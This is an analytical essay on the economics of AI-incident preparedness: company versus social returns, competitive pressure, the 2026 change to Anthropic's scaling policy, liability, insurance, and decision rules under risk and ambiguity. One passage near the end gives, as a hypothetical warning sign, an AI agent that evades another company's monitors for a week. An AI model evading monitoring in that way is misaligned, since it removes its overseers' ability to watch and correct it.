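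The $12 billion company is in a similar position to the provider because it sells agents to other businesses. Suppose a major incident would cost its clients $400 million beyond the compensation they receive. The programme would save them $7.2 million on average. If clients were willing to pay half of this in higher fees, the company's return would rise from 19 to 37 per cent, but it would have no financial reason to count the other half.

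Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer with more training, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that the competing businesses are alike and that AI drives none of them out of the market. The model provides a plausible reason for underinvestment in everyday safety, but it does not measure the size of the shortfall.

### When rivals don't wait

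Delay costs a company more when its rivals don't delay. If every supplier holds back its new product for a month, most customers will wait, but if only one does, some of its customers will sign contracts elsewhere.

Suppose the $12 billion company and a similar rival are each considering a month-long safety review. A review would avoid $8 million of the expected losses of the company that does it. The delay would cost each company $1 million if both did a review. If only one did, it would lose $15 million in profit and the other would gain $10 million. The company's net gain would be:

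| | Rival does a review | Rival does no review |
|---|---|---|
| Company does a review | +$7m | −$7m |
| Company does no review | +$10m | $0 |

The company is better off skipping the review whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both will probably skip it, although each would be $7 million better off if both did a review. A rule requiring both to do one could therefore benefit them, even without counting the harm to the public.

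Anthropic used a similar argument when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not introduce the required safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

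Anthropic calls this a collective action problem in its new policy. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe. Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. One company might also be unable to introduce some of the strongest safeguards alone.

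The old commitment was weaker than it appeared. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They had thought it unlikely that the company would pause. Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised public risk reports every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

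Even so, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep, partly because a mandatory pause gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

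Anthropic's main argument is that a lone pause could have a poor return for society as well as for the company. This depends on how rivals respond. Suppose four laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one could halve its own chance by pausing. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the chance for each of the other three by more than about 0.17 percentage points. That could happen if the least careful laboratory gained the most customers and staff, but Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of how much a pause would raise rivals' risk.

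The argument also serves the commercial interests of Anthropic, which raised $30 billion from investors that month. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan denies that the company gave in to market incentives, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a website that summarised his comments to TIME. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more, since both led to the same decision. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September shows that a laboratory will sometimes stop on its own after an incident, but a long or open-ended pause would cost much more.

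### Liability, fines and insurance

Governments could narrow the gap by making the company pay for more of the $90 billion of harm to others. Raising damages would not help once the claims exceeded the company's assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets and can influence the company, such as a parent corporation. If a parent with more than $100 billion had to pay for all the harm, its return on the programme would be 469 per cent. The threat of prison might also deter managers when the prospect of the company's bankruptcy would not, though criminal penalties are expensive to impose.

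A fine for missing safeguards can work better than damages after a disaster, because the company can still pay it. Moving from the $20 million programme to the $155 million one would leave the company about $82 million worse off, so the expected fine would have to exceed that amount to make the larger programme worthwhile for the company. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the company had kept the smaller programme, the fine itself would have to exceed about $164 million.

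In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents and minimum safety standards can both increase investment in safety, but they also reduce profits. Strict rules could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but cost public money. These results assume perfect enforcement, which is unrealistic if a regulator can't reliably measure how safe a model is. Shavell objects that a company that follows safety rules still doesn't pay for the harm its activity causes, so it may take on too much risky business.

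Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for the expected harm in advance. At a 0.5 per cent probability, cover for the full $100 billion would cost at least $500 million over five years. The company would not buy this cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear.

If the law required this cover, the effect on safety would depend on whether the insurer could verify the programme. An insurer that could do so would lower the premium by $100 million, giving the company a strong reason to adopt the programme. Otherwise, the premium would stay the same and the programme would save the fully insured company nothing. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance could then lead companies to take less care than if they were uninsured, because they would no longer risk losing their own assets.

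Such requirements can also exclude useful companies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that they may prevent people with few assets from taking part in an activity. A start-up worth $100 million could not pay a $500 million premium. A rule that AI companies must own at least $100 billion would exclude the $12 billion company even if it could pay for the expected harm.

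A company may find it hard to insure even much smaller AI losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Jackson warns in RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that insurers may struggle to assess and price AI risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people similarly worried that insurers would stop covering terrorism.

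Insurance is especially difficult to price when one fault could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $200 million in a year. But if all the clients use the same AI model and fail together, it has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer would need far more capital and would probably charge much more.

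Jackson suggests learning from terrorism insurance, which combined private coverage with government support for the largest losses. But if the government offered this support for free, AI companies would have less reason to reduce the risk.

An insurance exclusion can increase a company's return on preparedness because the company then bears the loss itself. If the $12 billion company had insurance that paid $100 million after a major incident, its return would be 10 per cent. Losing that cover would raise the return to 19 per cent. This gives the company a stronger reason to prevent the incident but may leave less money for the victims.

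### Benefits in ordinary years

Preparedness might also pay for itself privately by making a company more reliable. In Jackson's example, a runner-up that adopts AI later could overtake the leader because its accident costs are 5 per cent lower. How quickly it catches up depends heavily on how costly accidents are. Suppose AI brings each company $100 million a year and accidents cost the leader $95 million. The leader keeps $5 million a year and the runner-up $9.75 million, so the runner-up makes up a three-year head start in a little over three years. If accidents cost the leader only $20 million, the leader keeps $80 million a year and the runner-up $81 million, so catching up takes 240 years.

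Jackson describes his scenarios as notional and assumes that accident costs stay constant. He also does not say how much the runner-up spends to become more resilient. Shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote that the costs of AI incidents had so far been relatively modest, which suggests that the large competitive advantage in his illustration is still hypothetical.

Jackson cites some evidence from other fields, including a study of resilience and financial performance and several that link supply-chain disruption to falls in share prices. These studies support the claim that disruption is expensive. They are weaker evidence that preparing for AI incidents pays, because good management may make companies both more resilient and more profitable. Jackson also reports that a search for papers on companies, resilience and competitive advantage returned more than 200,000 results,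 but that measures academic interest, not the size of the benefit.

Still, the ordinary benefits would not have to be large. If the programme brought the $12 billion company about $7.7 million over five years with no serious incident, or about $1.5 million a year, it would break even without counting the company-threatening scenario. That money would come from fewer small errors, less downtime and contracts with cautious clients. Jackson gives the example of an agent that mistakenly orders thousands of parts instead of one. A limit on orders per hour would contain that mistake, and the company could see the saving in its accounts.

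Other companies' weak safeguards could reduce these benefits. Jackson compares AI with infrastructure security after 2001, when researchers worried that businesses would not protect themselves because an unprotected supplier could still bring them down. If half of the company's major incidents came through suppliers that its programme could not influence, the programme's effectiveness in that scenario would fall from 40 to 20 per cent and the return from 19 to −8 per cent. Jackson suggests that groups of businesses agree to invest together, which would raise the return for each of them.

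A company also has a stronger incentive to adopt safeguards that bring everyday benefits. For example, it has good reason to limit what its agents can order or to keep a backup system, because it will probably use both. It has much less reason to pay for a measure that would help only in a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, even if that measure has the highest return for society.

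## Should a decision follow the expected value when it rests on a rare scenario?

The $12 billion company's programme has an expected return of 19 per cent but will probably lose money. Funding it can still be sensible, but the usual argument that gains and losses average out is weak for a company that may not survive its worst loss.

### The long-run argument

By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent bets gets closer to the expected value as the number of bets grows. A casino can therefore ignore its luck on any one evening.

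The company is in a different position. The programme gains $3.8 million on average, but its result ranges from a loss of $20 million to a gain of almost $2 billion. The company would have to run the programme for about 4,100 five-year periods, or more than 20,000 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of a net gain. Without the programme, it could expect about 20 company-threatening incidents in that time, and it might not survive the first.

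A better version of the argument covers all the decisions someone makes, even if they are of different kinds. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people consider the whole series a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value. Zhao is writing about moral decisions, but a board also makes hundreds of choices about products, hiring and prices, and most of the good and bad luck in those will cancel out.

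Good and bad luck can't cancel out over repeated gambles if one result ends the series. Suppose a company can take a gamble every year with a 99 per cent chance of raising its value by 2 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Each gamble raises the company's expected value by 0.98 per cent, since 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. After 100 years of gambling, the company's value is 2.65 times as high on average, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of still existing. The average is high because the company is worth 7.2 times its starting value if it survives.

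This objection to expected value favours the preparedness programme. The $20 million is a six-hundredth of the company's value, so the company could waste that much many times over. It could not take the $10 billion loss more than once, and the programme makes that loss less likely.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory replaces money with utility, a number for how much someone prefers an outcome. By this standard, the best act is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by probability, even if the decision is made only once.

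The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows that a choice can depend on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their ranking. Someone going for a walk thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. She likes being dry without an umbrella best, being dry with one second and getting wet least. If these have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, she should take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, she should leave it, because taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Her ranking is the same, but getting wet is now only slightly worse than carrying an umbrella. Likewise, a board has to decide how much worse it would be to lose $10 billion than $600 million.

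The case for applying the theory to a single decision comes from representation theorems. These start from conditions that seem reasonable for any set of preferences. One is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another is independence, which means that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 10 per cent chance of A to a 10 per cent chance of B, if the other 90 per cent is the same either way. Anyone who meets these and a few more technical conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if she faces the choice only once.

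Under the theory, a programme that will probably lose money can therefore be the right choice. The essay *Expected Utility Maximization* defends this as the theory's most distinctive feature. But the theorems don't show that utility is the same as money, so they don't imply that a board should maximise expected dollars. They also can't justify the theory to someone who rejects one of their conditions. The encyclopedia's entry on *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) names four major challenges to the theory, and two of them, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities, matter for the company.

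### Risk aversion

Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. In his example, a lottery ticket has an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. It would be reasonable for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket.

A common way to express this is to make utility the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. If the company has $12 billion and loses $10 billion, its utility falls by ln(12) − ln(2) = 1.79. Cutting the chance of that loss from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent raises expected utility by 0.001 × 1.79 = 0.00179. Adding $21.5 million to a certain $12 billion would raise it by the same amount, so the cut is worth about $21.5 million, although it avoids only $10 million of expected loss. (The most the company would pay in advance is slightly less, $21.1 million, because it would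 also be paying in the futures that leave it with only $2 billion.)

With logarithmic utility, the whole programme's benefit is worth about $35.7 million instead of $23.8 million, if all its effect in the worst scenario comes from prevention. The break-even probability falls from 0.31 per cent to about 0.14 per cent.

Risk aversion also affects which safeguards are best. The programme could avoid the same $10 million of expected loss by reducing the damage from $10 billion to $8 billion and leaving the probability at 0.5 per cent:

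| How the company treats risk | Value of cutting the chance to 0.4% | Value of cutting the loss to $8bn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $10m | $10m |
| Logarithmic utility | $21.5m | $41.7m |
| Risk aversion of 2, as in Weitzman's example | $60m | $183m |
| Risk-weighted, with squared probabilities | $20m | $20m |

With logarithmic utility, mitigation is worth almost twice as much as prevention, because it saves money when the company would need it most. A shutdown procedure that limits a disaster could therefore be a better purchase than another test before launch.

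The last row uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that separates utility from attitudes to risk. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe it as the best-defended alternative. The company starts from its worst outcome, $2 billion, and adds the $10 billion it might keep, multiplied by a transformed probability of keeping it. If the company squares the probability, a 99.5 per cent chance counts as 99.0 per cent and a 99.6 per cent chance as 99.2 per cent, so the improvement is worth about $20 million.

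A board could justify almost any budget by choosing its degree of risk aversion after seeing the results. Logarithmic utility also breaks down when the company could lose everything. If the incident left the company with $10 million instead of $2 billion, cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $85 million. If it left nothing, expected utility would be infinitely low with or without the cut, so the calculation could not value the cut. This is a small version of the problem in Weitzman's dismal theorem, but shareholders don't lose everything when one company fails.

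### Shareholders who own many companies

A company's owners may not want it to be risk-averse on their behalf. Suppose an investor has $1 million in shares, of which $1,000 is in the AI company. A company-threatening incident would cost her $833. Cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 83 cents to her in expected value, and assuming logarithmic utility adds less than a twentieth of a cent. If all shareholders were like her, together they would value the cut at almost exactly $10 million.

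This is a strong argument against using the company's own $12 billion as its "wealth". It is weaker for a founder with most of her money in the company, and for employees, who can't diversify their jobs. But directors who protect those jobs at the shareholders' expense should say so.

Diversification doesn't help if the whole market falls at once. Suppose the incident also makes investors fear that other AI systems have the same fault, and the investor's other shares lose 5 per cent. She then loses about $50,800 instead of $833, and preventing the incident is worth about 61 times as much to her. She would want the company to spend far more than its own losses justify, because she also owns shares in the other companies the incident would harm.

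Even if the programme saved the company without preventing the wider fall, it would be worth more than its expected value, because money is more useful to the investor when she is poorer. If the market fell by 30 per cent, an extra dollar would be worth 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much to her under logarithmic utility, so the $10 million benefit would be worth about $14 million. The case for risk neutrality is therefore good when a failure affects one company but poor when a disaster affects the economy.

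### Why large risks can't be judged one at a time

A government deciding whether to spend money on AI safety usually compares the cost with the benefits without considering other disasters. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can give the wrong answer even if every estimate is correct.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would reduce it to a quarter. Society has a risk aversion of 2 and can avert a catastrophe by giving up a fraction of its consumption both now and at the future date. If there were only one catastrophe, society would give up as much as 33 per cent to avert it. If the other were still going to happen, society would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert the first, because it would be poorer and each remaining unit of consumption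 would matter more.

Averting either catastrophe alone is worth 40 per cent, but averting both is worth only 60 per cent, not 80. Suppose averting each one costs 35 per cent. Each project then passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Total welfare is always negative in this model, so values closer to zero are better. It is −5 if society averts neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. Society should therefore avert one and accept the other, because after paying once it can less easily afford to pay again.

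Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *w* be the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up to avert a catastrophe, *τ* the fraction that averting it costs, and *η* risk aversion, which must be above 1. They convert both into utility:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

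(1 + sum of the *B*s) ÷ (product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Starting with the best project and working down the list can miss the best combination. In another example, one catastrophe has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and two smaller ones each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. Averting only the large one scores 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33, which beats averting either small one alone. Averting all three scores 1.37. Averting just the two small ones scores highest, at 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 = 1.41.

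Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, not including AI: a pandemic virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of them passes a cost-benefit test on its own. At a risk aversion of 2, society should avert all but climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At 4, it should avert climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The answer changes because climate catastrophe is unlikely but very severe, which matters more to a more risk-averse society. Martin and Pindyck call these numbers rough, and several are subjective guesses.

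The problem grows with the amount spent. If the AI company had a risk aversion of 2 and had already bought another safeguard worth 1 per cent of its value, its preparedness programme would need a benefit-cost ratio above about 1.01 instead of 1. The programme's ratio is 1.19, so the board can ignore the effect. Martin and Pindyck find that with logarithmic utility the problem disappears and society can judge each catastrophe alone. A government with plans as large as Jones's can't ignore it so easily. If it spent his published figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI safety and the same again on both pandemics and nuclear war, it would commit 47 per cent of GDP.

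Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. Suppose society faces many small catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent. Society should avert about 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, but only 6 if its risk aversion is 4.

### Pascal's mugging

Maximising expected value can also lead to absurd choices when a probability is extremely small. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is one in a quadrillion. The mugger then promises something worth two quadrillion times as much as the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value and his utility has no upper limit, he should hand over the wallet, and if he lowers his estimate of the probability, the mugger can raise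 the offer. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* points out that this argument, unlike Pascal's original wager about God, doesn't need an infinite reward.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough gain is preferable to a certain modest one, however small the chance of getting it. Harris's *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* gives the example of someone with £1,500 to donate. She could buy mosquito nets and probably save a life, or she could fund a project to simulate human brains, which is probably physically impossible but might allow valuable life to continue indefinitely. If the possible benefit is large enough, expected value favours the simulations.

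Most people would choose the nets, but a rule that always avoids fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. She dies that night after making 50,000 trades, which had left her with less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life.

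Each trade looked good, but the series as a whole ended badly. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three unattractive results. A "reckless" theory accepts the final ticket. A "timid" theory refuses some trade that slightly lowers the probability of winning, however much larger the prize. A third kind of theory denies that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

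They show that timidity leads to strange choices, although it may sound like ordinary caution. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can make it save 10,000 instead, but if activated it then has a 1 per cent risk of a fault that limits it to 999. That is clearly an improvement. She can then raise the usual number to 100,000 and lower the number saved after a fault to 998. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people and a 0.1 per cent chance that the machine runs but saves nobody. A timid theory implies that at least one of these steps is not an improvement, although each one multiplies the usual number saved by ten and lowers the number saved after a fault by only one.

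*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. Wilkinson objects that if we reject it, a choice today could depend on events nobody can affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, and people would sometimes have to ignore a ranking they know they would accept if they learned more. These are serious problems for a general theory of value, but they are a weaker reason to hand over a wallet, because someone can find every alternative flawed and still trust her judgement about the mugger.

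The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the simpler solution of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. He calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If the analyst split the company-threatening scenario into a million variants, each would have a probability of about one in 200 million, and she might ignore them all.

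The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people should group similar outcomes before applying the threshold, and should judge repeated choices together. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the risk in any one mile is negligible, but the lifetime risk is about 1 in 100 and justifies a habit of wearing a seatbelt. For the company, a 0.5 per cent risk over five years is about 1 in 365,000 a day, so a board that voted daily on whether to keep the monitors running could wrongly dismiss the risk each time.

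*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) argues that any precise version of grouping either leads back to verdicts much like fanaticism or produces circular preferences. Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, according to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that reason may require neither fanaticism nor its rejection. On that view, a person could refuse the mugger without holding that everyone else must refuse too.

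### Is 0.3 per cent too small to act on?

The company's break-even probability of 0.31 per cent, or 1 in 320, is too high to raise this problem. It is about a third of the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which people rightly take seriously. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* notes how little anyone has written about where to set the threshold for ignoring a probability, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends ignoring tiny probabilities, calls even a threshold of 1 in 100,000 implausibly high.

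The change in probability that the programme produces could be a fairer measure, since that is what the company pays for. If all of the programme's effectiveness came from prevention, it would lower a 0.31 per cent risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. That is still more than 60 times as large as 1 in 100,000.

The company also can't lose more than $12 billion, whereas in Pascal's mugging the prize grows as fast as the probability shrinks. At a weight of one in a million, the company-threatening scenario would add at most $2,400 to the programme's expected benefit. A private return therefore can't depend on a chance that small, however bad the imagined disaster is.

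Some arguments for public spending on AI safety depend on very small changes in risk. A $1 billion national programme could break even by lowering the annual chance of everyone's death by 1 in 3.4 million, which is too small a change to detect. Counting future generations lets expected value justify spending on far smaller changes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes an estimate of 10^24 future people and a cost of about $4,000 to save a life today. By expected value, any use of $4,000 that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^24 is then at least as good as saving that life. The post favours ignoring a chance that small, but still supports much more spending on existential risk because the best current projects probably reduce the risk by far more for the same money. It cites estimates that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by about 1 in 100,000.

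An analyst can therefore run a rough test by removing every effect smaller than 1 in 100,000. If the programme still looks worthwhile, the objection to tiny probabilities doesn't apply. The company's programme passes, but passing doesn't show that 0.5 per cent was the right weight.

### When nobody knows the weight

People often treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One contains 50 of each, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Many people offered $100 for drawing a red ball would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, and they choose the same urn when the $100 is for a black ball. No single probability explains both choices, because anyone who thinks red is unlikely in the unknown urn should think black is likely. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity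 aversion.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a decision rule called maxmin expected utility, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the company's analyst can say only that the weight of the company-threatening scenario is between 0.1 and 2 per cent. If the company simply wants to minimise its expected cost, including both the programme and any incidents, the figures are:

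| | Weight of 0.1% | Weight of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if the board funds the programme | $47.2m | $199.2m |
| Expected cost if it declines | $43.0m | $233.0m |
| Regret if it funds the programme | $4.2m | $0 |
| Regret if it declines | $0 | $33.8m |

Both options do worst at a weight of 2 per cent, where funding the programme costs $33.8 million less than not funding it, so the maxmin rule favours the programme. The analyst has to apply the rule to total costs, which reflect the danger the company already faces. If she looked only at the programme's net gain, she would compare a possible loss of $4.2 million with a certain zero and reject the programme.

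Maxmin can be very pessimistic because it uses only the worst probability for each option. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the decision-maker instead chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option under the same probabilities. Here, the maximum regret is $4.2 million for funding the programme and $33.8 million for declining, so the decision-maker funds it under this rule too.

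The answer depends on which weights the board allows into the range. The company's three advisers gave 0.01, 0.5 and 5 per cent:

| Range of weights | Largest regret from funding | Largest regret from declining | Minimax regret | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 5% | $6.0m | $93.8m | Fund | Fund |
| 0.01% to 0.5% | $6.0m | $3.8m | Decline | Fund |
| 0.01% to 0.3% | $6.0m | $0 | Decline | Decline |

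If the board dismisses the adviser who said 5 per cent, minimax regret changes from funding the programme to rejecting it. Because the programme's net value rises linearly with the probability assigned to the scenario, a board following the rule funds the programme whenever the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability of 0.31 per cent. In this case, it would make the same decision if it assumed that every probability in the range was equally likely, so adopting the rule does not, in effect, avoid guessing a probability.

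The minimax-regret choice can also depend on an option the board rejects. In the earlier example with a range of 0.1 to 2 per cent, the company might instead be able to use the money to launch a risky product early. The launch would gain $30 million on average at the low weight and lose $10 million at the high one. The largest regrets would then be $34.2 million for funding the programme, $33.8 million for doing nothing and $43.8 million for the launch. Doing nothing would have the smallest, so it would replace funding the programme as the minimax-regret choice, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. The regret table is still useful for showing a board how expensive each mistake could be, but it shouldn't settle a close decision.

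### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making, a method RAND researchers developed for long-term policy, starts with a plan instead of a probability. Analysts test the plan on a computer against thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, and try to change the plan so it fails less often. They bring in probabilities late, if at all, to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter.

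The company's programme is not worthwhile mainly when the scenario that threatens the company is very unlikely or the safeguards do little to reduce its probability or damage. Knowing this, the directors can look for changes that would make the programme worthwhile even in those cases.

One answer might be to spend in stages. Suppose an $8 million core programme would avoid $10 million of expected losses from contained and major incidents, and 5 per cent of the loss from a company-threatening one. The company would spend the other $12 million only if a warning sign, such as a serious incident at a similar company, showed that the weight was high. Starting this second stage late would lose a quarter of its extra benefit.

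| Plan | Average gain at a weight of 0.1% | Average gain at a weight of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $0 | $0 |
| Full programme now | −$4.2m | +$33.8m |
| Core now, the rest after a warning | +$2.5m | +$25.4m |

The staged plan has an expected gain at both weights. At the high weight it gains about $8 million less than the full programme, which a cautious board might accept to avoid an expected loss at either weight. The full programme is still narrowly better under minimax regret, because its largest regret is now $6.7 million, compared with $8.4 million for the staged plan.

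The staged plan depends on a reliable warning sign. If no warning came before the disaster, the company would have only the core programme, and its average gain at the high weight would be $12 million. A false alarm at the low weight would make the company spend the other $12 million for little benefit. An analyst using robust decision-making can find this weakness if she tests the plan against missed warnings and false alarms, but someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test.

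## How should a board use the estimate?

The programme will probably save nothing, but it could save $2 billion. A board that sees only "19 per cent" might think it saves a little money every year. Before voting, the directors need to see where the figure comes from, how wrong it could be and who produced it.

### What a board paper should show

For the $12 billion company, a one-page summary might look like this:

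| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Spend $20 million over five years on testing, security, monitoring and a rehearsed response |
| Most likely result | No serious incident (80%), so the company spends $20 million and avoids no losses |
| Average result | Avoids $23.8 million of losses, a return of 19% |
| Range | −21% if the chance of a company-threatening incident is 0.1%, +169% if it is 2% |
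| Break-even probability | 0.31%, or about 1 in 320, for a company-threatening incident |
| Share of the benefit | Contained incidents 13%, major incidents 45%, company-threatening incidents 42% |
| Who chose the weights | The analyst, whose budget doesn't depend on the decision. Three advisers put the worst scenario at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5% |
| Weakest other estimate | The programme removes 20% of the loss in the worst scenario. Below 12.4%, it loses money |
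| What would change the weights | A company-threatening incident at a similar company, repeated failures of monitoring there, or a large change in what the company's own agents can do |
| Left out | Harm to others. If they would bear $90 billion in the worst scenario, the social return is 469% |

The most likely result is listed before the average so that directors know what they are approving. Directors who have read that the programme will probably prevent no losses are less likely to call it a failure when nothing happens.

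The range reflects uncertainty in only one input. If the programme reduced the loss in the worst scenario by 10 per cent instead of 20, the range would run from −26 to +69 per cent. A paper that gives a range should therefore list the inputs the analyst varied.

If directors see each adviser's answer separately, they can ask why the advisers disagree. Part of the disagreement may be over facts, such as whether client contracts cap the company's liability, which the board can settle without any opinion about AI.

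The entry on what evidence would change the weights is the hardest to write. If the programme's sponsor can't name any evidence that would lower the weight of the worst scenario, the directors have good reason to distrust that weight.

### Funding in stages

The board can also approve part of the programme. In the staged plan described earlier, an $8 million core comes first and the company holds back the other $12 million until it has a warning. At the analyst's weight of 0.5 per cent for the worst scenario, the parts compare as follows:

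| | Cost | Expected avoided loss | Net value | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | $8m | $12.5m | +$4.5m | 56% |
| Second stage, if added now | $12m | $11.3m | −$0.7m | −6% |
| Whole programme | $20m | $23.8m | +$3.8m | 19% |

The company would do slightly better with the core alone. This result depends on the safety team's estimate of what $8 million can achieve, and the smoother curve used earlier made $20 million the best budget. But a board that saw only the overall return of 19 per cent would have no reason to ask whether to fund only the core.

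The second stage is worth its cost only if the worst scenario has a weight above 0.55 per cent. If the company starts the stage late and loses a quarter of the benefit, the weight must be above 0.81 per cent. The board can use this second threshold to help choose its triggers.

Suppose the directors think the weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per cent. Then a similar company suffers an incident that threatens its survival, which is about nine times as likely if the higher weight is right. The directors should now be 90 per cent confident in the higher weight, which raises their average to 0.82 per cent, just enough to release the $12 million. A milder warning, such as an agent that evades another company's monitors for a week, might be only three times as likely under the higher weight. It would raise the average to 0.7 per cent, so the board should wait. Two such warnings would be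 enough if they were independent.

The board should write down these triggers when it approves the core. After an incident at a rival, the safety team will probably treat it as a warning, while the sales team will probably blame the rival's carelessness. The directors could agree in advance to require a report from the head of security within a week of such an event and to vote on the $12 million within a month.

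The board also needs a trigger for cutting the programme. The core loses money if it achieves less than 64 per cent of what the safety team expects, so the board should reconsider it if test results are poor. A yearly review would catch gradual changes that no single event reveals. For example, giving the company's agents access to clients' payment systems could raise the probability of a large loss even if no incident occurs.

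### Sponsors and the optimizer's curse

A safety team that wants $20 million has an interest in a high estimate, and it doesn't need to exaggerate much to get one. It could raise the weight, loss and effectiveness in the worst scenario by a fifth each, to 0.6 per cent, $12 billion and 24 per cent. None of these figures looks outlandish, but together they would raise the estimated return from 19 to 55 per cent. A product manager who wants the same money could lower the three original figures by a fifth each and report a return of −5 per cent.

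Someone with no stake in the budget should choose the weights, and the paper should record any later changes to them. It is harder to get an independent estimate of how well the safeguards work, because the safety team that runs them knows the most about them. An outside tester could check the team's estimate, or the board could ask the product manager to argue against it in writing.

If a board compares several estimates and picks the highest, it tends to pick one that is too high by chance. The chosen project then returns less than estimated, on average, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

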